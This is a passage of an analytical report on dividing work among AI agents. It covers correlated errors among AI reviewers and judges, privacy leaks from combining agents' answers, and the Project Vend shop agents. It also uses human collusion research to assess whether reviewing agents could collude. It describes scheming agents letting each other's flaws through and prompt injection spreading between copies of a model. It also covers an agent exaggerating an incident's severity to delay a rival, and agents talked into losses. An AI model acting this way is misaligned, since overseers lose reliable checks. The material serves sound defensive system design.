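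Limits on individual agents can fail even when each limit is very strict. Suppose one role publishes a random bit, and another publishes whether that bit matches a secret bit. Either message alone reveals nothing about the secret, but together they reveal it completely. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that a chain of agents can leak significantly more than the limits on its members suggest. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for tracking privacy loss across an entire workflow, because current accounting treats each stage separately.

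### Private facts from harmless answers

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured how easily someone can combine several agents' answers. In one of their examples, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has purchase records, and a third has insurance records. Someone who questions all three learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

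The experiment used 119 scenarios in which no agent held enough information to reveal the answer alone. The answer was private in some scenarios and harmless in others. A questioning agent based on Qwen3-32B received a correct plan for finding the answer and carried it out one question at a time. The defending agents could answer or refuse. The table gives the percentage of private facts that the questioner completely failed to learn, followed by the percentage of harmless tasks it completed.

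| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons before answering | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| It also knows the sensitive combinations and its past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| It also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent votes several times, and any vote can block | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
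| Agents share their histories, and any agent can block | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

An agent's own history helped GPT-5 a great deal but didn't help Qwen. Patil and colleagues favour shared histories because these give strong protection with relatively few unnecessary refusals. Much of the protection may come from the veto, since a single Qwen agent that voted repeatedly blocked more private facts than a group did. But the group completed 70.2% of harmless tasks and the lone voter 57.4%, and the difference was similar with Gemini. A wider view seems to help agents recognise when an answer is safe.

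In every defence except the simplest, the agents knew in advance which combinations were sensitive. This made their task easier than it would be in practice, because few companies could write a complete list. However, the test also gave the questioners plans that real questioners would have to devise themselves. Even with shared histories, the agents handled both the private and the harmless version correctly in only 53% to 62% of paired scenarios. Training may improve this. *PrivAct* (2026) reports better overall results on the same scenarios after training a small defending model to protect privacy.

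A single agent with broad access can also combine facts without help from an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes an assistant that can read its user's bank statements, calendar, contacts and search history. It infers that the user may be planning to join a competitor and includes this inference in a report to the user's manager. If a separate agent had read each source, none would have had all the clues.

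A research agent's web searches may let an observer piece together a company's private plans, even if each search reveals little on its own. Separate access would not prevent this. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) addresses it by training the agent with a penalty for searches that help a model of the observer infer private facts.

### A role that can only object

In the scheduling example, a narrow view would protect the interview. Pandey and colleagues suggest generating the offers from a calendar that shows only whether each slot is free, so that the reason a slot is taken cannot affect them. But the nine models needed a wide view to notice the leak. A team can try to get both benefits by keeping the working roles narrow and adding an objector, a role that sees everything but can only stop a step until a person has looked at it.

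Consider the release team's original design, in which the reader can see the writer's comments. Suppose that every comment and every release must wait for the objector, and let O stand for its failure. The condition for a leak changes from W or R to

(W or R) and O.

The minimal cut sets are now {writer, objector} and {reader, objector}. Removing the comments also produced two-member sets, but adding an objector lets the writer keep asking questions. If the objector only reads the log afterwards, as the auditor does, each set still has only one member.

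If the objector stays silent when it should object, the team is no worse off than before it added the role. Other failures are more serious. An objector that rejects everything can halt all releases, so {objector} is a minimal cut set for stopping the team's work. It also has access to every secret, so any route from it to the outside is dangerous. Its verdict should therefore be only "continue" or "stop", and only people already allowed to see the secrets should read its reasons. It also reads text from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection.

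The enforcement layer has to ensure that the objector can do nothing but object. Chen and colleagues found that the model reviewing requests in one Codex mode could cause 134 of the 599 outcomes by itself. Such a reviewer adds protection on some routes but creates new single-member cut sets on others.

False records may go undetected even when all of the agents' records are visible. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), pairs of agents handled separate security incidents while competing for one shared slot that each needed to finish. An agent could delay its rival by altering the rival's incident, which was outside its assignment, or by exaggerating the severity of its own, which it had permission to set. A software guard and a model judge each blocked every attempt to alter the rival's incident, and avoidable missed deadlines fell from 15 and 14 out of 40 to at most one. Neither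 defence detected the exaggeration. An objector that saw both incidents could compare their reported severities, but it would need separate evidence, such as the original alerts, to know which agent was exaggerating.

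## When the roles are filled by similar models

With an objector added, at least two roles must fail for the leak to happen, but this helps only if the objector catches what the other roles miss. If one model fills every role, they may all miss the same mistake.

### Failures with a common cause

If the writer and the reviewer each fail in 1% of releases and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of releases. Engineers who design backup equipment know that the assumption of independence can be very wrong, because a single flood can disable both a pump and its spare.

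The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for such events. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures has a common cause, which disables every part in the group at once. The remaining failures strike each part separately. If each of n roles fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

If 30% of failures have a common cause, the first term is 0.3% however many roles there are.

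| Roles that must all fail | Independent failures | 30% with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.305% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.300% |

The third role barely helps because it protects only against coincidences, which two roles have already made rare. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software maker's manual, describes this as the most basic model of common causes, and its version leaves out the second term.

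The model may be too pessimistic about agents, since a misleading bug report could fool two reviewers and not a third. But the 0.3% figure is for ordinary cases, and an outsider who can file many reports will look for one that fools every role and may succeed much more often.

Most studies of AI models report a correlation, r, instead of β. It is 0 when two models' errors are independent and 1 when they always err on the same cases. If two roles each fail with probability p, both fail with probability

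p² + rp(1 − p).

With p = 1% and r = 0.3, this comes to 0.307%, so r has nearly the same effect here as β.

### What nine judges are worth

The correlation also determines how much a panel of judges gains from its size. Suppose there are k judges, the variance of each one's error is σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

(kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²) / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

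With n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

As k grows, n approaches 1/r, so adding more judges of the same kind eventually achieves almost nothing.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted any departure from their majority as an error. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives

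9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

At that correlation, no panel could be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

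People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the errors are disputed readings. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result, because the panel was worth only 2.67 independent judges even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On two more sets of sentences and a test of choosing the better of two answers, the panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 judges. Rewording the instructions made little difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

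A release team would probably let any reviewer block a release instead of taking a majority vote. In Kohli's main test, the average model erred on about 32% of the pairs, and all nine erred on 5.1%. If one correct judge were enough to stop an error, the panel would have stopped most errors, but nine independent judges with the same error rates would have let through fewer than one pair in a thousand.

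### Other measurements of shared errors

A reviewer is least useful when it would have made the same mistake as the writer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random guesses. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably choose the same one more often than chance.

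More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models sharing a developer. Errors also correlated when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so a team that chose these two for variety would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

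Similarity can also bias a judge's verdicts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured it as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Nine judges then marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The link weakened but remained significant for every judge after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

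For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen scored 41%. A code reviewer with this bias would be too ready to approve changes by a model like itself. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

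Correlations were even higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Excluding questions whose answers had probably appeared in the models' training data left the correlation almost unchanged.

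Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, which may have used easier or harder questions. A surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, so even forecasters with nothing else in common would show some correlation.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 fairly small models to questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.906 if the answers came from the same model and 0.591 if they came from different models. Thirty copies of one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators, and averaging their answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7%.

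After three rounds of discussion, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error its members shared had hardly changed. Agreement reached this way could easily reassure a person who saw only the final answers.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same question long before they had AI reviewers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides each output. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

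Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

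Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some tests eight failed together. The students also named mostly the same parts of the problem as the hardest. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it.

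AI agents produced a similar pattern forty years later. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems, which used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs from different agents, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs. Many made the same geometrical error, using the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

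Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the drop in the average probably came from outvoting one poor program, which caused more than half of all the individual failures.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Different prompts, including one that asked for an unconventional solution, hardly changed which tests the programs failed. This suggests that giving two copies of a model different job descriptions does little to make their mistakes independent.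 Programs also failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest values they must accept, and an attacker would probably try those.

A team would struggle to prove that its roles fail independently. To check that two of them fail together in only 0.01% of releases, it would need tens of thousands of releases and a reliable way to learn which were bad. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli make the stronger claim that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in life-critical software, because such software has to fail so rarely.

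### Whether a different developer helps

The most obvious remedy is to run the reviewer on another company's model. Researchers disagree about how much this helps, partly because they disagree about whether models from the same family make more similar errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) finds that 17 models that handle both images and text are equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers AI judges, and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compares fact-checkers from two families, Qwen and Gemma.

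| Study | Are models from one family more alike? |
|---|---|
| *Hidden Clones* | Yes. The error correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them |
| Kim and colleagues | Somewhat. Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on one set of questions and 2 on the other |
| Kohli | Slightly, at about 0.44 against 0.39, but the three most similar pairs came from different developers |
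| Fortuna and Bertalanič | No clear difference |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | It depends on the dataset |
| *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* | No. The Gemma model and the larger Qwen model erred more alike than two sizes of Qwen |

The studies use different tasks and define "model family" differently. Kohli groups models by developer, while *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) counts the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 as separate families.

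The evidence more consistently shows that copies of one model are a poor choice. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a large gap between copies and different models, as did Nogueira and colleagues. Retraining a copy does not make it very different either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of two judges trained from the same model with different random starting points had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

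In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85.

However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from a third developer, did no better than the model that wrote the material. Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors.

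The release team would probably benefit from a capable reviewer model from another developer, but this may remove only a modest fraction of the failures that the writer and reviewer would otherwise share. The team could learn more by testing several candidates on its own past bugs, then choose the one that best catches what the writer's model misses.

### Project Vend's approving agent

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested an approving agent in a real business. With its partner Andon Labs, it let an agent called Claudius run a small shop for Anthropic's staff. In the first phase Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling goods at a loss.

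Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic moved Claudius to newer Claude models and gave it better tools for tracking customers, costs and suppliers. Anthropic also added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, which used the same underlying model as Claudius. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that every financial decision needed Cash's approval.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic acknowledges that this may have been in spite of Cash.

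Cash and Claudius also reinforced each other's odder ideas. They sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius was also easy to mislead during the vote to choose the chief executive's name. An employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a large group of colleagues had backed one suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in and give the role to Cash, as they had planned.

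Anthropic attributes many of Cash's weaknesses to the model it shared with Claudius. It suspects that training to be helpful led the agents to make business decisions the way a friend who wants to be nice would. In the beta-factor model's terms, a friendly customer was a common cause of failure, because anyone who could charm Claudius had a good chance of charming its supervisor too.

Another new agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom goods with its own set of tools, and many of them sold at a decent profit. Anthropic partly credits the clear separation between Clothius's job and Claudius's, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. This supports dividing work by task. But Clothius did not judge Claudius's decisions, so its success does not show that it would have been a better approver than Cash.

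Anthropic said that making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them, was among the changes that helped most. Claudius also could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to go through a person for every purchase. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period and reported no comparison with a chief executive running on a different model, so the separate effect of each change is unclear.

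### Shared mistakes and shared aims

These studies measure mistakes, not whether two models share a hidden aim. Correlated errors are a poor guide to shared aims, because two models could have the same aim without making similar mistakes, or the reverse.

The risk from hidden aims also has to be calculated differently, because a mistake happens only in some releases, while a schemer could be looking for an opportunity in all of them. Suppose a given model has a 1% chance of being a schemer, and that if it is, its copies are too. If that model fills both the writer's and the reviewer's roles, there is a 1% chance that both agents are schemers. If two different models fill the roles, each with an independent 1% chance, the chance that both are schemers is 0.01%. Two schemers would still have to cooperate, or at least let each other's work through, to break a rule jointly.

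A reviewer from another developer might therefore be more valuable against scheming than against mistakes. But developers train their models with similar methods and on much of the same text, so the models' aims may not be independent either. None of these studies estimates how closely those aims are linked. They also don't test whether a planted instruction that takes over one copy of a model would take over a second copy that reads it, which seems likely in at least some cases.

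### Checks that fail in other ways

The team needs a check that isn't affected by the common cause that makes both the writer and the reviewer fail in 0.3% of releases. One option is a specification from outside the model, with tests that show whether the code meets it. Zietsman (2026) argues that without such a specification, a reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

Zietsman planted a bug in each of five functions, each breaking a rule from a specialist field. Four AI reviewers, using models from three developers, examined every function five times without seeing the rule. None of them noticed that one function broke a rule of medical coding. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended the wrong figures as correct all five times. Tests written from the rules caught all five bugs, but the comparison is biased towards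 the tests because whoever planted the bugs already knew where they were.

A specification can cause the same fault in several programs written from it. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared faults in their programs to an ambiguous passage about angles in the specification. Having models write the specification also brings back some of the risk of shared errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports that two incorrect AI-written specifications made the same error 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. Using a different formal language for each specification lowered the rates to 21.9% and 5.7%. For the rules that matter most, a person should therefore write the specification or at least check it closely.

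Messages that sway a language model don't affect rule-based software, such as the team's signing software. A program that refused any sale below cost would have kept Claudius from selling at a loss, however persuasive the customer was. But such checks catch only what their rules describe, as the gate in Jing's benchmark showed, and an attacker who finds a gap in a rule can keep using it until someone fixes the rule.

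Human approval probably adds more independence than another model does. Kohli estimated that, on sentence tasks, ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, while the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5. The estimate for people is approximate because it treats them as interchangeable.

People and models may also share some biases, since models learn from what people write. Spiro found that the errors human forecasters made before ChatGPT's release followed much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors, although the comparison covered only five topics. A human approver, like an AI one, needs to see the code itself, because the AI reviewer's summary will leave out whatever the reviewer missed.

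The team can judge each of these checks by how many shared failures it catches. If tests written from an outside specification caught half of them, the chance of a bad release would fall from about 0.3% to about 0.15%. Adding a third reviewer that uses the same model would leave it at about 0.3%.

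## What happens when people in separated roles collude

Separated roles can fail together by accident or because the agents in them collude. Much of the evidence about collusion comes from people, some of whom have always conspired to get around separated duties.

### The price of an honest supervisor

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation as an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The owner cannot watch the worker directly and relies on the supervisor's reports. The supervisor and the worker may both gain by deceiving the owner, so the owner has to account for this when setting their pay.

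Suppose a repair job is equally likely to be easy or hard. An easy job costs the worker $4,000 in time and materials and a hard one costs $6,000, but only the worker knows which it is. The owner has to offer $6,000 to get hard jobs done, so the worker can call every job hard and gain $2,000 on the easy ones. The owner therefore hires a supervisor, who needs to earn an average of $200 a job. When a job is easy, the supervisor has a 60% chance of finding proof that it is. If the owner sees the proof, the owner pays the worker only $4,000. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it.

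An honest supervisor saves the owner an average of 0.5 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $600 a job, or $400 after pay. But whenever the supervisor finds proof, the worker would pay up to $2,000 to keep it hidden. Secret payments are awkward to make and to spend, so suppose that each dollar of a bribe is worth only 80 cents to the supervisor. The largest possible bribe is then worth $1,600, and to prevent it the owner has to offer at least as much for the proof. In general, the reward R must satisfy

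R ≥ kG,

where G is the worker's gain from silence and k is the value to the supervisor of each dollar of the bribe.

The supervisor finds proof in 30% of all jobs, so a $1,600 reward costs an average of $480 a job. If the supervisor accepts this as full payment, the owner's net saving falls from $400 to $120 a job. If the supervisor dislikes the uncertain income and insists on a fixed $200 as well, the owner is $80 a job worse off than with no supervisor.

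The owner can also make collusion less profitable. Ordering a smaller repair whenever the worker calls a job hard might halve both G and the necessary reward, but some hard jobs would then be only partly done. A software team could similarly send each new release to only 1% of users for the first week. Roles that colluded on a malicious release would then gain less from it, but honest improvements would reach most users a week late.

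### Bringing in an outside auditor

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) adds a second kind of auditor. In its model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors are expensive but do not collude.

In the repair example, suppose an outsider charges $1,000 to check a job and examines a random 10% of those for which the supervisor reports no proof. If the outsider discovers that the supervisor hid proof, the worker repays the $2,000 and the supervisor loses a position worth $10,000. The reward now has to satisfy

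R ≥ k(1 − p)G − pL = 0.8 × 0.9 × $2,000 − 0.1 × $10,000 = $440,

where p is the chance of an outside check and L is what the supervisor stands to lose. An honest supervisor reports no proof in 70% of jobs, so the outsider checks 7% of jobs at an average cost of $70 a job. The supervisor's $200 can cover the rewards, which average $132. The owner's net saving is therefore $330, compared with $120 without the outsider.

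Nearly all the improvement depends on the supervisor having something to lose. If L were zero, the reward would have to be $1,440, and the owner would save only $98 a job. The outsider would then cost more than the checks were worth as a deterrent.

Punishing the worker more harshly can backfire. Kofman and Lawarree show that a heavier punishment raises the bribe the guilty party may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. If proof also cost the worker a job worth $3,000, the worker would pay up to $5,000 for silence. Without outside checks, the owner would have to offer the supervisor $4,000 for proof that saves only $2,000. If the threat stopped workers from lying, the owner would seldom have to pay. But evidence is sometimes wrong, and a worker facing an unjust punishment has just as much reason to bribe the supervisor.

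Some supervisors would refuse a bribe without any reward, but the owner may not know which ones. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) points out that preventing collusion then means rewarding honest and dishonest supervisors alike, so tolerating some collusion can be cheaper. In the repair example without an outsider, paying a flat $200 and accepting some bribery is better unless more than about 47% of supervisors are corruptible. This reasoning works well for small, repeated losses but poorly for a signing key, because one malicious release could cost far more than years of rewards.

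A worker can also pay the supervisor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) treats this separately from collusion to hide a result. An outsider searching for hidden proof would find none, because the supervisor never collected any. A reviewing agent that approves code without reading it would likewise have no findings to uncover, so the team would have to check the reviewer's work as well as its verdicts.

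### What fraud investigators report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about people who defraud their employers. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. About half the cases involved more than one person.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
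| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get past controls more easily. But these are raw comparisons, and a large fraud may need more people. Seniority may matter too, since the median loss was $475,000 for frauds by owners or executives and $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees.

Many of the accomplices worked outside the organisation. Suppliers made up 29% and customers 11%, while other employees made up 48%. Dividing duties among employees does little to stop a buyer and a supplier from agreeing on a false invoice, unless someone else checks the price and the delivery.

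When the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asked for the main weakness behind each fraud, investigators blamed missing controls in 33% of cases, people overriding existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. About a third of the frauds therefore provide little evidence of how well controls work, because the organisation lacked them. The overrides are more worrying for a team that already separates its roles, because the administrator of its enforcement layer may be able to override its controls too.

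The survey cannot show how much separating roles reduces fraud. ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had recently completed, and only if they were reasonably sure who was responsible. This leaves out frauds that people never attempted because they lacked a necessary partner. It also leaves out frauds that succeeded unnoticed, and well-organised groups may be good at avoiding detection.

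Even the high share of frauds that involve collusion is ambiguous, because preventing frauds by individuals raises that share. Suppose that, without separation, some companies would suffer 100 frauds by people acting alone and 100 by people colluding. If separating duties prevented 90 of the individual frauds and none of the others, 100 of the remaining 110 frauds, or 91%, would involve collusion. Separation would look useless even though it had prevented almost half of all the frauds.

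### One man in two roles at Barings

Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after one employee held two roles that banks normally keep separate. Nick Leeson ran both its futures trading in Singapore and the settlement office there, which recorded the trades and handled payments for them. A settlement office can normally expose a trader's hidden losses because its records will not match the trader's. Leeson controlled both sets of records and hid his losses in account 88888. The losses eventually reached £827 million, more than the bank could cover.

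Leeson did not need an accomplice with separate authority. His settlement clerks worked for him, so adding more of them would not have created an independent check. A coordinating agent that can instruct and replace its reviewer has similar power over that reviewer.

Barings's internal auditors warned in 1994 that Leeson should not hold both jobs, but managers did not separate them in time. Separating the jobs might not have been enough to save the bank, because its London office kept sending Leeson the money he asked for without establishing which customers' trades the money was for.

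### Auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors were separate from the factories but depended on them for work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system for two years and left the others under the old one.

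| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
| Whether accuracy affected pay | No | Yes, in the second year |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the independent checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good.

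The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors were not the main explanation. But some auditors still misreported, and readings just below the particle limit remained more common in their reports than in the independent checks.

The factories also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. Duflo and colleagues link this to the fact that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The size of the average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of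 readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

Rotation and the threat of punishment had not kept auditors honest under the old system. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But a lenient auditor could still expect work from other factories, and the regulator rarely gave the reports more than a formal review. Auditors also often charged less than the measurements would have cost, so some had probably not taken them all, which resembles Bac and Kucuksenel's payment for not looking.

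The trial changed several incentives for bribery at once. Random assignment and central payment stopped factories from rewarding a lenient auditor with more business, repeat measurements made a false report riskier, and the accuracy bonus paid auditors for honest ones. Duflo and colleagues could not measure the effect of each change separately. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They also expected some of the changes to work poorly alone. For example, repeat measurements would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

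### Lying together

In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi tested whether working with a partner makes people more dishonest. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then rolled a die in private and reported the result. If the two reported numbers matched, each player received that many euros. Otherwise neither received anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

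The pairs reported a match in 81.5% of rounds, compared with the 16.7% expected on average from honest players. People who played both parts alone also lied, but less often, reporting a match in 55% of rounds. When the second player received a fixed payment of one euro, reported matches fell to about 42%. Fixing the first player's pay reduced them by a similar amount, even though only the second player could turn a report into a match.

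The partners also seemed to influence each other. In five pairs, the first player reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 second players always reported a match. A first player could signal willingness to collude by reporting an improbable run of sixes, without having to propose a deal.

The comparison between pairs and individuals is based on 20 pairs and 36 people. Weisel and Shalvi repeated the experiment in the UK and got similar results, but they tested only pairs. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) also tried to replicate it and stressed the importance of context. FORRT, which catalogues replications, lists the result of that attempt as mixed, based on the paper's abstract.

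*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental conditions with 10,923 participants. People lied more when their partners lied and as the rounds went on, but less when lying harmed a third party. According to Scientific American, groups took on average only 35.6% of the extra profit that lying offered. *Honesty of Groups* (Muehlheusser, Promann and colleagues, 2024) found that larger groups lied more, in an experiment with 477 groups. This is a reason to doubt that adding a third person to a check always makes it stronger.

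Leib and colleagues included only experiments in which nobody punished lying, so their results show how willing people are to collude when it is safe. People who commit a real fraud together risk punishment and may betray each other.

### What carries over to AI agents

The bribe model assumes that the owner knows roughly what would tempt the supervisor. With people, money is a reasonable guess. But a reviewing agent has no obvious use for $1,600, and if it shares a hidden aim with the writer, it needs no bribe because it already wants the planted flaw, so the owner can't calculate a reward for honesty with any confidence. Limiting what collusion could achieve is more dependable, because a malicious release that reaches 1% of users does less damage whatever the agents' motives.

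Shared incentives may still matter. If a developer trains the writer and the reviewer to maximise the number of finished releases, both do well when the reviewer approves bad work, like the pairs who were paid for matching dice. The developer could instead score the reviewer on how many planted flaws it catches and how much good work it wrongly rejects, similar to the Gujarat auditors' accuracy bonus. The experiments on people make this a sensible precaution, but they don't show that a language model would respond the same way.

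Fear of punishment is a weaker safeguard against collusion among AI agents. A copy of a model that will shut down at the end of its task has no career to protect, so L in the formula may be close to zero. A scheming agent might care whether the company keeps using its model, but that could lead it to wait for an opportunity worth the risk. Because it is doubtful that outside checks would deter agents, they are useful mainly for stopping a bad release or revealing it early.

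A company learns more from catching one agent than from catching one employee. In ACFE's survey, 88% of fraudsters had never faced a fraud charge, and catching one reveals little about whether other employees are honest. If one copy of a model knowingly approves a malicious change, every other copy is suspect, and the company can withdraw them all within minutes. Doing so could stop the company's work entirely if it has no other model ready.

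Companies rotate staff and enforce holidays partly so that a replacement can notice what the usual person has been hiding. In ACFE's survey, frauds by people who refused to take holidays lasted a median of 18 months, compared with 12 months for all cases. Replacing one copy of a model with another is much less useful, because the new copy may make the same choice in the same situation. One advantage over human rotation is that a fresh copy without the old one's notes cannot remember an agreement made in an earlier session, although it may find traces of one in shared files. Switching to a different model is closer to bringing in a new employee.

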